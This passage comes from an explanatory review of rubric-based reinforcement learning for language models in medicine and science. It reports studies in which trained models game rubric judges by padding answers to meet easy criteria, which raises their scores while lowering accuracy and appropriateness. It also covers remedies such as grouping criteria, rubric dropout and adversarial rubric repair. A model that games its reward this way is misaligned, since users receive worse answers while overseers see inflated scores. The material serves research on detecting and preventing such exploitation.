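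| Treating implied content as stated | 34.6% | The criterion asks for a warning not to drive, but the response says only that the drug causes drowsiness |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | The criterion asks for a particular drug interaction, but the response says only that medicines can interact |

The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was almost the same. The most common specific error, at 32.9%, was to pass a criterion with several required parts when one was missing. This broke an explicit instruction in the judges' prompt to pass a criterion only if the response met all of it. Splitting these criteria into their parts might work better than repeating the instruction, but the researchers didn't test this.

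In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) tested whether a judge's passes depend on the required content. They took 1,000 responses that had earned credit during training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met a particular criterion, leaving the general statements. GPT-4o-mini still passed the criterion in 82.0% of the cases it had passed before, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted general statements and left the required content, the figures were 93.1% and 95.0%. Deleting the required content rather than general statements therefore lowered the pass rate by only 11 points for GPT-4o-mini and 25 for GPT-5.4-mini. Some of the original passes may have been wrong, and in those cases GPT-5.5 would have had little to delete.

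### When the rubric leaves something out

A stronger judge reduces verifier failure, but it can't apply a criterion that is missing from the rubric. To look for gaps in the rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel members compare the original model's responses with those of the model trained on medical prompts with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. The next table gives the panel's average ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7.

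| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The average response had also grown from 2,086 characters to 5,778. In science, the overall rating fell by 0.31 with the strong judge and by 1.65 with the weak one.

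The judges without a rubric still had a written standard. Their prompt included conciseness among the qualities to rate and an instruction to score a long list containing several errors below a shorter, fully accurate response. So the experiment compares two specifications that produce different rankings of the models, and no human readers compared the responses to check which ranking was right.

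*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar reversal in medicine. In blind comparisons without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's answers in 65.7% of pairs and GPT-5.6 Luna in 93.6%. In science, DeepSeek preferred them in 1.2% of pairs and Luna in 90.3%, so either one judge is badly wrong or they apply very different standards. In creative and other writing, both almost always preferred the trained model, so training against a rubric doesn't make answers worse in every field.

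A likely reason for the bias towards completeness is that it is easier to list what an answer should contain than every way it could go wrong. In the medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues examined, criteria that reward the presence of something carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that penalise errors or unwanted material carried 8.6%. Suppose that an extra sentence has probability $p$ of earning a criterion with weight $w_+$ and probability $q$ of triggering a listed fault with weight $w_-$. Its expected effect on the score is

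$$\frac{p\,w_+ - q\,w_-}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

If the rubric doesn't list the fault, $w_-$ is zero and adding the sentence can't lower the expected score. During training, the share of presence criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the other group fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

The evidence for this explanation is correlational. For a given prompt, responses that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). The proportion of claims that were false was almost uncorrelated with the number of presence criteria met (−0.01), which suggests that the longer responses contained more errors mainly because they made more claims. The researchers did not change the balance of the rubric and train again, which they would have needed to do to show that the balance caused the decline. They also trained each configuration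 only once.

### Grouping criteria that must all hold

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the decline to the weighted sum more than to missing criteria. Under a sum, a response that fails to send a patient to hospital can make up the lost points with a reminder to drink water. Before any training, the researchers edited answers to 300 medical cases to see how the score changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the score by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

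Their remedy puts related criteria into groups, and a group earns its weight only if the response meets every criterion in it. If the model meets criterion $i$ with probability $p_i$, independently of the others, the gain in expected score from raising $p_i$ is

$$\frac{W_g}{\sum_h W_h}\prod_{j \in g,\; j \neq i} p_j,$$

where $W_g$ is the combined weight of the group $g$ that contains $i$. In a group of three where the model meets each of the other two criteria half the time, improving on the third earns only a quarter of the group's weight. An easy criterion is therefore worth little until the model can also meet the hard ones.

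The researchers trained Qwen3-4B three times with each of several versions of the reward. In the table, "coverage" is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each case, and "appropriateness" is the score on a separate set of physicians' criteria about whether the answer gets the main decision right. DeepSeek-V4-Pro assigned both scores.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
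| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping the criteria without changing them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. The full method also had a model rewrite each group and add a condition that voids it, which recovered a little more. Shorter answers hardly helped, so length alone does not explain the loss.

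In medicine, letting the judge read the whole list and give one overall score worked as well as the full method. This complicates the case for scoring each criterion separately, which is supposed to limit the influence of impressions the list doesn't cover. In this experiment, the freedom to use such impressions may have let the judge account for a serious omission. Grouping recovered less in science, at most 3.2 points with the criteria unchanged and 7.5 after rewriting.

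Both explanations for the decline could be correct. When criterion scores are summed, an answer can make up for a missed decision by meeting easy criteria, and without penalties, extra material doesn't lower its score. Even with the full method, the trained model scored far below the untrained model on appropriateness, and its answers were still about three times as long.

### Dropping criteria at random

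Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, removed a random 30 to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step. They graded all responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stayed comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion then raises the score only at the steps that keep that criterion.

GPT-4o-mini judged answers during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 regraded the model's answers to separate benchmark questions every 20 steps. Late in Qwen3-8B's training, dropping about half the criteria raised Claude's average score from 28.2 to 30.1 in medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 in science. Across three model sizes, the largest gains were 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. Dropping semantically similar criteria together helped further, because a near-copy of a dropped criterion could no longer reward the same trick.

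The best scores during training differed much less. They were 31.5 with dropout and 31.2 without it in medicine, and 69.8 and 67.5 in science. Dropout mainly slowed the later decline. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given a better model than the late dropout runs did, but finding that peak requires a stronger judge or a check such as $\Delta$. Dropping 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse results than dropping none, and so did giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the responses. Each condition had one training run. Claude also graded with rubrics, so the gains are evidence against verifier failure but don't show that dropout fixes a bias towards completeness.

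### Revising the rubric

Fan and Yoon revised the rubric as the model changed. After each stage of training, their system gave more weight to the kinds of criteria the model often failed, and a language model proposed clearer wording for ambiguous criteria. For example, "considers the patient's location" could become "asks for the patient's location". The system accepted a new wording only if it made the judge agree more with a reference panel on held-out responses and a separate review found that the requirement was unchanged. The judge also had to check that each response contained the required content and supported it.

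The full method, which changes the rubric during training, scored 13.02 for accuracy with Qwen3-4B on the harder part of HealthBench. Keeping the rubric's text and weights fixed lowered that score by 3.17 points, to 9.85, and lowered a related model's score on a dental X-ray benchmark by 4.40 points. Training a fresh model on the final rubric recovered only 5.0% of the full method's gain on HealthBench and 20.7% on the dental benchmark. Its HealthBench score was 9.04, lower than with the original rubric kept fixed. The benefit seems to come from changing the rubric during training rather than from a better final text, though each result comes from a single run.

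The gain over other methods is less clear. On PubMedQA, a test of questions about medical research, the full method beat ordinary GRPO by 6.0 to 20.4 points but beat the best alternative training algorithm by only 0.2 to 1.8.

A developer can also look for gaps in a rubric before training starts. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write bad answers that earned full marks and to revise the rubric to catch them. For instance, an answer that named Paris as the capital of France but placed it in Asia passed a rubric that checked only the capital. Models trained on the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all those that controlled for length or style. The researchers call this indirect evidence that the repairs reduced exploitation of the rubrics.

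### Group-linked bias during training

In their main results, none of these five studies tracked dialect, names, first language or any other feature linked to a group during training. A rise in completeness or wrong passes doesn't show whether a model has also become worse for one group of users or less willing to write in a dialect.

The remedies might affect such a bias differently from the errors they were designed for. Suppose a judge passes the standard English version of an answer 90% of the time on each of three criteria, and the dialect version 85% of the time. A weighted sum gives a gap of 5 points. If the criteria are grouped so that all three must hold, and the verdicts are independent, the pass rates become 72.9% and 61.4%, a gap of 11.5 points. With pass rates of 30% and 25% on each criterion, grouping would shrink the gap to about 1 point. So whether grouping helps would depend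 on how often the judge passes each criterion.

Dropout has a different limitation. If $\delta_j$ is how far a response's verdict on criterion $j$ departs from the average for that prompt, and training drops each criterion with probability $f$, the response's lead before rescaling has mean and variance

$$(1-f)\sum_j w_j\delta_j \quad\text{and}\quad f(1-f)\sum_j w_j^2\delta_j^2.$$

If one response leads another by 10 marks and each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, the average lead falls to 5 marks, whether it came from one criterion or from ten worth a mark each. But the standard deviation is 5 marks in the first case and about 1.6 in the second. Yang, Guo and colleagues suggest, as an intuition they haven't proved, that dropout discourages tricks aimed at one criterion because it creates this noise. A small penalty for dialect on every criterion would produce little noise, so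 dropout would probably leave most of the penalty in place.
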